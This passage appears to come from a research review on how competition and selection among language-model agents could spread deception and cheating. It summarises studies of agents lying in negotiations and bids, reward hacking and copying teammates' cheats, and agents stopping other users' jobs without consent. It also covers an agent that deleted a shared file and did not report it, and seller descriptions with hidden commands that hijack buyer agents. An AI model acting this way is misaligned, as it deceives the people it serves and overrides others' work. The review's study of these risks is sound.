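The coins do worse than level 1 up to a capacity of 3 and better from 4 upwards, which is the crossover Johnson found. At a capacity of 1, they overload the system in 94% of rounds, compared with 91.5% at level 5. They avoid overloads at high capacity by leaving much of it unused, as did the level-5 agents, which made only three or four requests a round. The crossover is therefore weak evidence about intelligence, although coins can't explain every result, since forming groups reduced overloads by 12 percentage points at a capacity of 2.

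Johnson also reports that at a capacity of 1, followers at level 5 won 84.2% of rounds while the system overloaded in 91.5%. An agent also "wins" by holding back during an overload, so these figures don't show that a few agents prospered while the system failed. At most one agent can get the resource in any round, and only in the 8.5% of rounds without an overload, so at least about 90% of the followers' wins came from not asking. An agent that never asked would have won about 92% of the time without getting the resource.

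### Larger models in the same game

Mori and Johnson tested commercial language models in groups of three or four and told them the system's capacity. With four agents and room for two, larger models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller ones in 53.8%. Agents choosing at random, with average demand equal to capacity, would overload it in 31%.

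The comparison between model sizes is shaky because the runs also differed in the agents' assigned personalities and in how the researchers added randomness. Personality alone made a bigger difference than the gap between model sizes. With three agents and room for one, larger models overloaded the system in 25% of rounds when prompted to be cautious and in 89% when prompted to be optimistic.

Part of the gap from the random benchmark comes from the rewards. The researchers told agents to maximise their own score, and Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the best request rate for scoring can differ from the one that matches capacity. Suppose four agents each request access half the time. A request then succeeds half the time, while holding back wins only when all three others make a request, which happens one time in eight. Agents that ask more often therefore score better and spread. If *p*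 is the average request rate, the two choices do equally well when

$$(1-p)^3 + 3p(1-p)^2 = p^3,$$

which gives a rate of about 65% and overloads in 57% of rounds. Selection on individual scores would thus nearly double the number of overloads without any change in reasoning ability. The smaller models were already close to that figure. Only the larger models' further excess needs another explanation, such as similar reasoning.

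### Capacity that agents leave idle

Agents that crowd onto one resource may leave another unused. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), sixteen agents each had one job to run on either of two servers before a deadline. Server A failed and then recovered, but for two rounds the status report still listed it as down. Agents rarely tried server A unless the instructions explained that it could recover. In a controlled test without that explanation, two models never chose it in 1,152 decisions.

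The agents then saw a record of a successful job on server A. With one round left, nine jobs remained, and A had room for six and server B for two. Four of the five models sent nearly every job to A, so only about six finished, although eight could have. The fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured B and finished 4.9 jobs on average. An agent that noticed where the others were going could have switched to B and been certain to finish, instead of having a two-in-three chance at A. Even with reasoning switched on, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 sent every valid request to A. Telling Claude Haiku 5.5 how many agents remained made no difference.

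Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent its own random number without explaining what it was for. Average completions rose from 6.0 to 7.25 with Sol and from 5.0 to 7.25 with Gemini, but Haiku ignored the numbers and kept choosing A. When each group shared a single number from the same set instead, the averages fell to 5.1 with Sol and 5.5 with Gemini, even though the overall share of jobs sent to each server barely changed. The agents needed something to make them choose differently from one another, and better evidence about the servers couldn't provide it. Sol seems to have used its number to randomize its choice. It never chose B when the number was below 0.7 and chose B two thirds of the time when it was higher.

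### Agents that work for different people

The agents in these games could not talk to each other, but those in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) often could. Each agent worked for a different user, and the agents shared a computing budget, a queue for software changes, a clinic's calendar or a group booking. The paper compares these teams with a single coordinator that served every user.

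The coordinator generally did better than the team. With Claude Opus 5, it achieved 64% of the best possible result when dividing the computing budget, while the team achieved 30%. In the clinic, the coordinator rebooked patients in 84% of cases and the team in about 70%. For group bookings, the coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the team did.

Many of these failures had little to do with reasoning depth. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the proportion of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In group bookings, other agents nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had it in view only 47% to 67% of the time. When the researchers reran failed bookings and made agents read their messages before checkout, Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of them,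 compared with 46% when the bookings were rerun without that requirement. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the team's success rate to 95%, above the coordinator's.

In the computing task, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually produced better group results than runs of the same scenario without it. Choosing agents by group results could therefore favour ones that override others' work.

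In more than half of the group bookings by Claude teams, at least one agent also made a claim about a person that its information didn't support. Claude Opus 5, which itself ran some of these teams, identified the claims. Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgements against human ones or establish that the claims caused failures. It is also unclear whether the claims helped the agents that made them, as deception would.

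### When individual success helps the group

Users who choose agents by their own results select for individual success, which sometimes helps the group. With the two servers, agents that always chose B would do better than the rest while they were rare, and would spread until about 19% of the population chose B. The group would then finish 7.3 jobs on average, close to the maximum of 7.4 that independent agents can expect. In the bar game, the same process raises overloads from 31% to 57%, because each agent that requests access ignores the harm to others' chances. In the farmers' problem, those who pay for the accurate forecast stabilize prices for everyone but earn nothing extra when prices are stable.

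Selection also has to preserve the mixture of strategies it produces. An agent alone on the quiet road scores well, but a developer who copies it to every driver will put them all on the same road. Copying an agent that chooses at random with the right odds avoids this problem. However, its average score would be no higher than that of the fixed strategies around it, so a developer who ranks agents by score has no particular reason to pick it.

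Crowding also gives agents a reason to mislead each other. In the road experiment, the warning kept nearly everyone off the quieter road, and the few agents who drove on it had trips of about 25 minutes. The agents couldn't send such warnings themselves, but one that could would benefit if the others believed its warning. It wouldn't need to understand why the warning works, since a message that once kept others away could spread by copying.

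## Experiments with competing language-model agents

A supplier's agent can deceive a client by working out which lie the client will believe, or by repeating a false promise that happens to be in its prompt. To find out which kind of agent competition favours, an experiment would have to vary both how deeply agents reason and which agents get copied. Most experiments with language models vary only one. Some give a model more time to reason and test whether it deceives more skilfully, while others reward winning and test whether false claims become more common.

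### Patient traitors

In the five-player version of the party game Avalon, three players are loyal and two are traitors. The traitors know each other, and one loyal player, Merlin, also knows who they are. Each round, a leader proposes a team for a mission, and everyone discusses it and votes. The team members then secretly play a success or a failure card, and one failure card ruins the mission. The traitors win by ruining three missions. If the loyal side completes three first, the traitors can still win by guessing who Merlin is.

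A traitor who ruins the first mission gets a quick point but comes under suspicion, while one who lets early missions succeed can earn trust and use it later. The second strategy, like any planned lie, takes at least one step of nested reasoning.

In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) had agents built on GPT-5.1 play 188 games. Eighteen of these games, all with five players, were used to compare three settings of the model's reasoning effort.

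| Reasoning effort | Thinking time per decision | Games with patient betrayal | Games in which traitors ruined three missions | Correct guesses of Merlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.5 seconds | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 3 |
| Medium | 37.5 seconds | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 4 |
| High | 107 seconds | 4 of 6 | 2 or 3 of 6 | All 3 or 4 |

Ellawela's headline comparison is that patient betrayals occurred in 75% of the medium- and high-effort games combined and in 36% of 76 low-effort games, most or all of which came from other parts of the study. If the true rate at low effort were 36%, six games would contain no patient betrayals about 7% of the time, so the zero in the table may be partly luck. More thinking probably makes the tactic more common, but the rate was no higher at high effort than at medium.

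Patience also didn't clearly help the traitors win. The paper doesn't report wins by reasoning effort, but they can be inferred from the guesses, because traitors guess Merlin only after the loyal side has completed three missions. By that count, traitors ruined three missions no more often at higher effort than at low effort. Both teams apparently had the same effort setting, so the loyal players were thinking longer too. Patient betrayal is also a familiar tactic among human players, and the model may have recalled it from its training data rather than worked it out.

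In another part of the study, the agents had notes on earlier games, including who had been a traitor. The same five agents played 50 games together. The two that the others praised most in the first 20 games joined 46% more mission teams in the last 30 than the two praised least. Roles were random and every agent ran the same model, so an agent's loyalty in past games was little evidence of its loyalty in the current one. One agent warned that relying on past games "can be a trap". Across groups of five to ten players, traitors won 40 of 60 games when players had notes and 48 of 60 when they didn't, a difference that chance could explain.

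### Buyers with something to hide

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran negotiations in which hiding information is profitable. The agents were built on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller bargain over the size of an order and the payment for it. Only the buyer knows whether demand for the product is high or low. A buyer facing high demand expects a larger profit, so it has a reason to pretend that demand is low and avoid a high price.

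Another language model read each buyer's messages and private reasoning and classified its strategy. High-demand buyers posed as the other type in an average of 13.8% of their turns, and low-demand buyers, who had little reason to, in 1.3%. The rate rose with capability, from 4.5% for the oldest and weakest models to 6.9% for the middle group and 11.1% for the most capable. Theory says this deception helps most when the buyer is impatient and the seller can exploit that, but high-demand buyers posed less often in that situation (9.2% of turns) than when both sides were patient (17.8%).

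Because capable models differ from weak ones in many ways besides reasoning, Liang and Xu isolated reasoning by running GPT-5.2 against itself at three levels of reasoning effort. From low to high effort, the average negotiation shortened from 2.95 rounds to 2.53. The buyer's share of the surplus, the total profit a deal creates, fell from 41.4% to 36.5%, though the change was not statistically significant. That share should have risen if reasoning had mainly made the buyer better at hiding its demand. But the seller was also reasoning more, and Liang and Xu did not count how often buyers hid their demand at each level.

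The experiments included matches between models of unequal ability. GPT-5.2 took 52.3% of the surplus when buying from the smaller GPT-5-mini and 64.8% when selling to it, an average of about 59%. Two copies of the same model average 50% if they take both roles equally often. With these shares as payoffs, GPT-5.2 would displace GPT-5-mini completely, and every remaining agent would then average 50%.

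The same calculation for the three companies' best models favours Gemini 3 Pro, which averaged 56% of the surplus against GPT-5.2 and 59% against Qwen3-Max. Liang and Xu link its success to bold first offers, which claimed 82% to 92% of the surplus. Google's agents were also more likely than the others to appeal to fairness while reasoning selfishly in private, though no human checked these classifications. The differences between the companies' models largely remained when agents could exchange only numerical offers. That comparison used copies of one model on both sides, but it suggests that success depended more on how much an agent demanded than on persuasive talk.

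Reasoning seems to have helped most in avoiding bad deals. The two models without a reasoning mode signed contracts that lost money for one side in 36% and 20% of cases, compared with at most 3% for each of the seven models with a reasoning mode. However, the two models were also the oldest of the nine. Competition could therefore favour agents that reason more because they make fewer mistakes, even if reasoning did not make them better at deceiving.

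### Measuring depth with puzzles

Neither study measured reasoning depth directly. Thinking time is a poor substitute, since a model can spend it on arithmetic instead. The usual direct test is a puzzle about nested beliefs, such as "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" This is a fourth-order question because it nests four people's beliefs.

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the number of nested beliefs in a question is often misleading. If all four people watched the cake's last move together, that one event settles the answer at every level. Suppose instead that Amy and Ben see the cake put in a cupboard, Ben leaves, and Amy sees it moved to the fridge. Amy's belief about where the cake is then rests on the second move, and her belief about Ben's belief rests on the first. The paper defines a question's effective order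 as the number of different events that settle its successive levels. The question "Where does Amy think Ben thinks the cake is?" has an effective order of two in this story, but only one if Ben stays to watch.

By this measure, only 3 of the 120 fourth-order questions in Hi-ToM, an established test, need four different events, and 89 need one or two. In 85% of them, the right answer is also the answer to a simpler question or the object's real location. A model could therefore score well without any fourth-order reasoning.

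You and colleagues then wrote questions that need a separate event at each level. Without extended thinking, the average accuracy of four leading models fell from 73.5% at the first order to 20.0% at the fourth. GPT-6 Sol did best, but its accuracy fell from 92.0% to 32.5%. People who couldn't reread the stories answered about 7% of the fourth-order questions correctly. In two smaller models that the researchers examined closely, wrong answers were often correct answers to a shallower question.

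Extended thinking raised average fourth-order accuracy to about 60%. Another method raised it to 83%. In that method, a model recorded who had witnessed each event and who knew about it, and an ordinary program then worked out the answer. A developer might therefore deepen agents' reasoning by adding a tool, without changing the model.

Extra reasoning can thus help a model track more deeply nested beliefs, but the puzzles have no opponent or payoffs and don't require a best response. An effective order of four also does not prove that a model took four nested steps to reach the answer, as You and colleagues acknowledge.

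Whether models reason strategically when they deceive seems to depend on the setting. In *The Structure of Deception*, Shi (2026) tested nine leading models in one-shot games where players announce a move before making it. In most cases of deception, the models' written reasoning showed no awareness of it. In repeated games, the deception was mostly premeditated. In a looser simulation about gathering resources, agents that planned to deceive did so by staying silent, which a count of false statements would miss.

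### Winning contracts after one revision

In a bidding experiment by Ying and colleagues, two agents compete for a client's job in each of 50 scenarios, and neither can meet all the client's requirements. For example, one client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. The first bidder is within budget but needs 21 days, and the second can finish in 10 days but charges at least $6,500.

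GPT-4o played the client and was told to judge the bids only on what the bidders said, including whether they explicitly promised to meet the requirements. A second copy, the auditor, compared each statement with the bidder's private profile. No one checked whether the winner delivered, and lying carried no penalty. Human experts who reviewed 50 sessions agreed with the client's choice in 96% of them, so the client was not unusually easy to mislead for a judge with only the transcripts.

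One bidder could revise its instructions once, after seeing the result and the client's feedback. The other bidder never revised its instructions, and the paper doesn't name that bidder's model. The table gives each model's results before and after the revision, both when its instructions didn't mention deception and when they allowed it. "Deceptive turns" contain at least one false claim. The last three models in the table are reasoning models.

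| Model | Wins, deception not mentioned | Deceptive turns, deception not mentioned | Wins, deception allowed | Deceptive turns, deception allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 8% → 44% | 52% → 68% | 12% → 56% | 70% → 82% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 4% → 20% | 40% → 60% | 4% → 24% | 66% → 74% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% → 32% | 44% → 56% | 0% → 30% | 64% → 70% |
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 64% → 78% | 8% → 46% | 78% → 86% |
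| Grok 4 | 10% → 40% | 36% → 48% | 10% → 42% | 50% → 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 54% → 70% | 6% → 46% | 72% → 82% |

Every model won more often and deceived in more of its turns after the revision. But the models had already made false claims in 84% to 94% of sessions before they had any feedback, even with no mention of deception. The revision raised the average number of false claims per session only from 3.3 to 3.7, while the average win rate rose from 6% to 37%. The agents may have learned to tell more effective lies, and they may also have learned to answer the client's requirements one by one, which would help an honest bidder too.

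The "before" figures are doubtful. They come from runs in which each bidder made a single pitch and the client had to choose one of the two. The two bidders' win rates should add up to 100%, as they do in the paper's longer debates. Yet no model won more than 12% of the time as the first bidder or 8% as the second, and the paper does not explain who won the other contracts. With one pitch each, the share of deceptive turns should also equal the share of sessions with a false claim, but for Qwen the paper gives 52% and 88%. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from a change in how the researchers ran or scored the sessions.

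### Why the result doesn't establish stability

Ying and colleagues call deception evolutionarily stable, but they never tested rare honest bidders against a population of liars. Even the unrevised bidders lied. The revised agents also had no clear advantage over these opponents. In 11 of the 12 results, they won less than half of the contracts, so if their opponents won the rest, selection would favour the opponents. (The first bidder may have had the harder private profiles, and a fair test would swap the two.)

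The comparison with honest agents is no clearer. In a smaller experiment with ten scenarios and three models, before revising their instructions, some agents were advised not to lie because "being caught will ruin your reputation". The experiment had no way to detect lies, and the agents' original instructions still allowed deception. With this advice, Gemini won every bid. Gemini and Kimi lied in only about 40% of their turns but made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, compared with roughly 3.7 for agents without advice. Kimi made a similar number, 5.5 per session, when the researchers encouraged it to deceive. Ying and colleagues define this measure as a count of false claims but interpret the higher number as greater "rhetorical intensity".

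The results don't establish the claim that deception transfers better than honesty to new situations, because agents advised to be honest also lied. After revising their instructions in one scenario, agents bid in nine others. Gemini and Qwen won every time after being encouraged to deceive, while Qwen won 67% of the time after being advised to be honest. Agents that hadn't revised their instructions won 11% to 22% of the time.

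The agents usually knew when they were being deceptive. Without advice, Gemini chose deception in its private reflections on 80% of turns, and Qwen did so on 60%. When asked afterwards, agents given no advice and those told to be honest identified all of their own false claims. When encouraged to deceive, Gemini and Qwen missed about three in ten.

### Reasoning models in the bidding experiment

On average, the three reasoning models won a higher percentage of bids after revision than the other three, although the paper also concludes that reasoning models waste effort on elaborate lies and win less efficiently. The reasoning models won 41% and the others 32% when deception was not mentioned, and 45% and 37% when it was allowed.

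In the debates where a reasoning model won only 12% to 20% of sessions, its opponent was also a reasoning model and won the other 80% to 88%. The paper cites the lower rates as a sign that reasoning models do badly. Only one debate pairing set a reasoning model against a non-reasoning one. In that pairing, Gemini beat Qwen in 64% of sessions when deception was allowed and 78% when it was not mentioned, while making false claims in fewer of its turns.

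This is modest evidence that reasoning helps a bidder win. The comparison has three models on each side, from different companies, so other differences between the models could explain the result. It also doesn't show that the reasoning models won by deceiving better.

### Retraining on what audiences like

Developers can also select for success by retraining models. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had small open-weight models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts for simulated audiences, then trained the models on the audiences' preferences. A 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% rise in vote share came with a 22.3% rise in disinformation. On social media, a 7.5% rise in engagement came with a 188.6% rise in disinformation. These are relative increases, so the largest could reflect a low starting rate. Misleading content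 increased even though the models had instructions to be truthful.

As with the copied promise of two-week delivery, an agent can develop this habit without modeling the listener's beliefs. Together with the bidding experiment, these results are good evidence that rewarding approval can increase false claims when the audience can't check them. Neither experiment included an audience that learned to distrust the speaker, or a population in which honest and deceptive agents could displace each other.

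### When partners can respond

Vallinder and Hughes (2024) ran selection on language-model agents over several generations. Agents could give resources to others, who received twice the amount given. The higher-scoring half of each generation survived, and newcomers saw the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Under this same selection process, populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous, while those of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash did not. The game measured generosity but did not test whether agents lied.

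Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, applied replicator dynamics to agents that can lie. All the agents ran on Gemma 3 12B, with one of three prompts. Neutral agents were given no goal beyond their own payoff, benevolent agents were told not to deceive or exploit others, and deceptive agents were told to mislead others for their own benefit. Pairs played 30 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with one move in ten reversed by random error. The average payoffs per round, apparently from games with messaging, were as follows.

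| Payoff to | against neutral | against deceptive | against benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| Deceptive | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| Benevolent | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

This table includes an invasion test, which the bidding experiment did not. In a population of deceivers, the residents earn 1.45, while a benevolent newcomer earns 1.68 and a neutral one 1.55, so either can spread. A deceptive newcomer to a benevolent or neutral population earns less than the residents. Deceivers broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, and their partners could respond by defecting.

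The benevolent type does at least slightly better than the others against every opponent, so the replicator dynamics favour it. Its margin over neutral agents in a neutral population is only 0.01, and it was stable in 70% of the datasets the researchers generated by resampling their games. Benevolent agents were honest but slow to forgive. Despite their name, they cooperated in only about a third of rounds, even with messages, and a population of them earns 1.90 per round, compared with 2.33 for a neutral population.

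Without messages, the outcome was less certain. A neutral population was stable in 86% of the resampled datasets and a deceptive one in 26%. Messages hurt deceivers in this game because honest agents could use them to explain accidental defections and return to cooperation.

The same messages helped deceivers when four agents shared a resource. Each round, every agent either harvests apples or cleans up waste, which reduces the supply of apples if it builds up. Waste grows by 8 units a round and each cleaner removes 4, so two cleaners are enough to keep it from accumulating. Cleaners earn nothing that round, and no one can exclude an agent that never cleans.

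| Group | Messages | Payoff to the lone agent | Payoff to each of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| One deceptive, three benevolent | No | 3.76 | 2.14 |
| One deceptive, three benevolent | Yes | 7.13 | 1.38 |
| One benevolent, three deceptive | No | 1.86 | 2.64 |
| One benevolent, three deceptive | Yes | 0.79 | 3.32 |

In 43% of the rounds in which they harvested, deceivers claimed they would clean. The others then cleaned more often, which left more apples for the deceivers. No group in the main results earned more than about 11.5 in total, or 2.9 per agent. A rare deceiver earning 7.13 would therefore spread quickly among honest agents.

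It's less clear that a population of deceivers would be stable. Tirapongprasert and colleagues point out that a lone benevolent agent earns less than the three deceivers in its group. In a large population, though, most deceivers would be in groups with no benevolent member, and the main results don't include the payoff for those groups. If four deceivers let the waste build up until they earned less than 0.79 each, a benevolent newcomer could spread despite earning less than the deceivers in its own group.

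The researchers also looked for signs of planned deception inside the model. The deceptive agents' written reasoning didn't show when they were about to break a promise, but a classifier could predict this perfectly from the model's internal activity. The classifier used activity from the moment the model stated its move, so it may have detected the decision to defect rather than an intention to mislead. The agents intended to keep only 25 of the 1,261 promises examined.

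### Lying without selection

Agents can compete without any selection between types. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, studied agents that build industry and armies while drawing on a shared natural environment, and all of them lose if they exhaust it. An attacker with five military units beats a neighbour with two, loses two units and can take up to three of the neighbour's industrial units. Agents can announce their next attack, so a false announcement might lead a neighbour to leave itself undefended.

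Agents lied about their attacks even without permission to lie. Permission mainly led to more bluffs and diversions, and only slightly increased direct betrayal. When agents received information about the state of the environment, they lied less and depleted the environment more slowly. The experimenters also misled the agents by telling them that green energy would restore the environment, when it only slowed the damage. Successful agents did not pass on their strategies, so the study shows that agents lied under competitive pressure but not whether liars would become more common.

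### Depth and selection in the same experiment

| Study | What varied in reasoning | What selection took place |
|---|---|---|
| Ellawela | Effort within one model | None |
| Liang and Xu | Effort within one model; ability across models | None |
| You and colleagues | Thinking on or off; depth of the questions | None |
| Shi | Different models | None |
| Ying and colleagues | Different models, with and without reasoning | One self-revision by one bidder |
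| El and Zou | Different models | Retraining on audience preferences |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Different models | Survival and imitation over generations |
| Tirapongprasert and colleagues | Nothing | Replicator dynamics calculated from payoffs |
| Bhandary and colleagues | Language models compared with fixed rules | None |

None of these studies varies reasoning depth within one model and also applies selection to a population. Ying and colleagues come closest, but they compare different models and do not study a population. The experiments with programs that read each other apply selection to agents with the same model without varying reasoning depth, while those with adaptive theory of mind vary depth but do not apply selection.

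Matches in which both sides reason at low effort, or both at high effort, show how a uniform population fares. Whether high effort would spread depends on how a high-effort agent does among low-effort ones, and neither Ellawela nor Liang and Xu report such a match. A bidding experiment could test this by pairing copies of one model at different levels of effort and letting the winners' share of the population grow. If some clients also checked claims and remembered broken promises, the experiment could show whether deeper reasoners deceive more successfully than agents that repeat a copied lie, or whether they gain mainly by making fewer mistakes.

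## What open deployments of AI agents select for

In the experiments with language-model agents, researchers chose the agents, wrote the rules and decided what counted as winning. In an open deployment, agents with different owners interact without such a designer, and customers, companies and the agents themselves select among them based on the results they can see. Those results are mostly sales, ratings and finished tasks, and an agent can improve all three without reasoning more deeply about what others will do.

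### Where agents with different owners meet

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) sort deployments by how much governance the agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations put agents on a shared platform and accept its rules. In open environments, agents run on public infrastructure with no central authority. The important difference for selection is who can remove an agent that deceives. A single organisation can switch it off and a platform can expel it, but in an open environment each potential victim has to recognise the deceptive agent on its own.

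The best-documented markets are still relatively controlled. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in December 2025 in which Claude agents traded belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. The agents posted listings and haggled on Slack without human intervention, and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees then exchanged the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

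*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, simulated a larger market. Assistant agents shopped on behalf of up to 100 invented customers among 300 invented restaurants or contractors. Each customer wanted certain items and amenities at the lowest price, and the assistants had to ask the businesses' agents for details.

OpenClaw, software for running personal agents, and Moltbook, a social network where such agents post, are closer to open environments. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) includes both in its monitoring of agents in real communities. Agents there have many owners and persist over time, but there is little evidence about which ones people copy or abandon.

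### What sales, ratings and finished tasks reward

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al.) distinguishes selection pressures from competitive pressures, which can exist even when nothing adapts. A market where agents haggle fiercely exerts no selection pressure if their owners never change them. When owners change their agents, adaptation can be much faster than biological evolution because they can duplicate an agent at will and rewrite any part of it.

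Hammond and colleagues warn that competition may favour traits such as aggression and dishonesty, especially if people select agents on their performance relative to others. If a platform promotes its top-ranked sellers, for example, an agent can rise in the ranking by giving up $1 to cost a rival $3. They also warn that agents may drive each other towards more sophisticated strategies by repeatedly exploiting each other's weaknesses. Agents learned to use tools this way in a simulated game of hide-and-seek. This process would select for reasoning depth if the weaknesses lay in what rivals believe.

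In the market that Bansal and colleagues built, speed mattered more than sophistication. Every model they tested favoured the first offer it received, which won 60% to 100% of the time, while the third rarely won. The preference was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, but it still took the first offer in 60% of cases and the third in 13%. If extra reasoning made a seller's offer to that buyer arrive third instead of first, the seller would need to earn 4.5 times as much per sale to break even. Most buyers also contacted only a small fraction of the businesses they found, so they never received many better offers.

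Project Deal tested whether users notice a better agent. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, and in two of them each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, compared with an average price of about $20. Opus users also closed about two more deals each than Haiku users.

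The participants rated both models' deals as almost equally fair. Of the 28 who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. Users' ratings would therefore have selected only weakly for the better model. A company that records thousands of sales could detect a 13% difference in price, but someone who sells one bicycle a year could not. Businesses' agents may therefore improve faster than consumers'. In simulations by Enquist and colleagues, this kind of one-sided adaptation made manipulation easier.

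Most of the price advantage would disappear if everyone switched to Opus. If the two effects are additive, sellers would get $2.68 more and buyers would bargain $2.45 of it back, so the average price would rise by only 23 cents. The extra deals could be a lasting benefit, but only if Opus found trades that Haiku would have missed.

Opus is better than Haiku in many ways, so its success doesn't show that deeper strategic reasoning helps. Prompts mattered less than the model. Sellers who told their agents to bargain aggressively didn't get significantly better prices once Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices, so other sellers would have gained little by copying that instruction.

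While arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, one Claude agent falsely wrote that it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the role of a human online. The false detail brought no obvious benefit, so it probably doesn't count as deception in the functional sense. But if such details helped to close deals, copying could spread them even if no agent had planned to lie.

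Selecting agents by the tasks they finish works well only if someone checks how they finished them. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models a set of cybersecurity puzzles. Without an instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved the puzzle legitimately only 26.1% of the time. Other passes came from searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answer from the test's own files. An owner who saw only the passes would rank an agent with those averages above an honest one that solved 40%.

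### Copying without selection

The speed of copying depends on the channel. A company can give a winning prompt to all its agents in a day, while retraining a model takes much longer. Agents that share a record of their work can copy each other even faster, without involving their owners.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected.

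In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If a single exposure gives an agent a 44% chance of cheating, a cheater whose work reaches three new agents produces 1.3 new cheaters on average, so the cheat keeps spreading, but with only two new agents the average falls to 0.9 and the cheat dies out.

Agents copied cheats whether or not the cheats succeeded, so the replicator dynamics doesn't describe this process. A false claim could therefore spread even if it earned less than an honest one. But Vaid's agents were teammates, and rivals on an open platform may see less of each other's work.

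### How much agents differ

Selection can act only on differences between agents, and models differ greatly in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, is a public record of safety tests, including one for cheating on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this test covers 25 scenarios, with five runs of each variant. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

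| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These figures aren't evidence that cheating rises with capability. Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5, and the Gemini 4 models cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates are rough, though. For Opus 5.5, the confidence interval is 1.2% to 7.8%.

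*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also found no clear relationship between capability and cheating. Every model tried to cheat in some of the institute's cybersecurity tests. A Chinese news report on the study, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with the newer GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in between at 11.4% and 12.6%. AISI concludes that the details of a model's training, including efforts to align it, substantially affect how often it cheats.

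Cheating is an imperfect proxy for deception because faking a result misleads whoever accepts it, but other rule-breaking may mislead nobody. Neither test measured reasoning depth.

### The price of a fresh start

A reputation system can make lying unprofitable, but only if a liar can't cheaply start again under a new name. Suppose a false promise gains a supplier *G*, clients expose it with probability *q*, and a clean record is worth *V* in future business. If a new identity costs *E* and clients trust newcomers as much as anyone else, lying pays when

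$$G > q \cdot \min(V, E).$$

If the supplier can't change identity, a 30% chance of being exposed and losing a record worth $1,000 makes the expected loss from the lie $300. The lie gains $200, so the supplier does better by being honest. If a new identity costs $20, the expected loss falls to $6. A fresh start would have to cost more than $667 to deter the lie. A platform could arrange this by requiring a deposit or by giving newcomers less business at first.

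Software agents can easily start again under a new identity. In Bansal and colleagues' market, an agent registers by sending a name and a description of its service, so an owner could run a thousand copies of one seller under different names. Reid and colleagues list identity standards for agents among the gaps in today's infrastructure. Google's payment protocol for agents, developed with more than 60 organisations including Mastercard and PayPal, uses cryptographically signed "mandates". These signatures can help show who authorised a payment, but they don't show whether the seller's promises are true.

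### Tricks that work on weaker buyers

Bansal and colleagues also tested dishonest product descriptions. Some sellers claimed awards they hadn't won, invented customer reviews or warned falsely that rivals' food was contaminated. Others hid commands in their descriptions that told buyers' agents to choose them. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models were vulnerable to several of these tricks, and often sent all their payments to sellers who used hidden commands. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of the tricks, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them.

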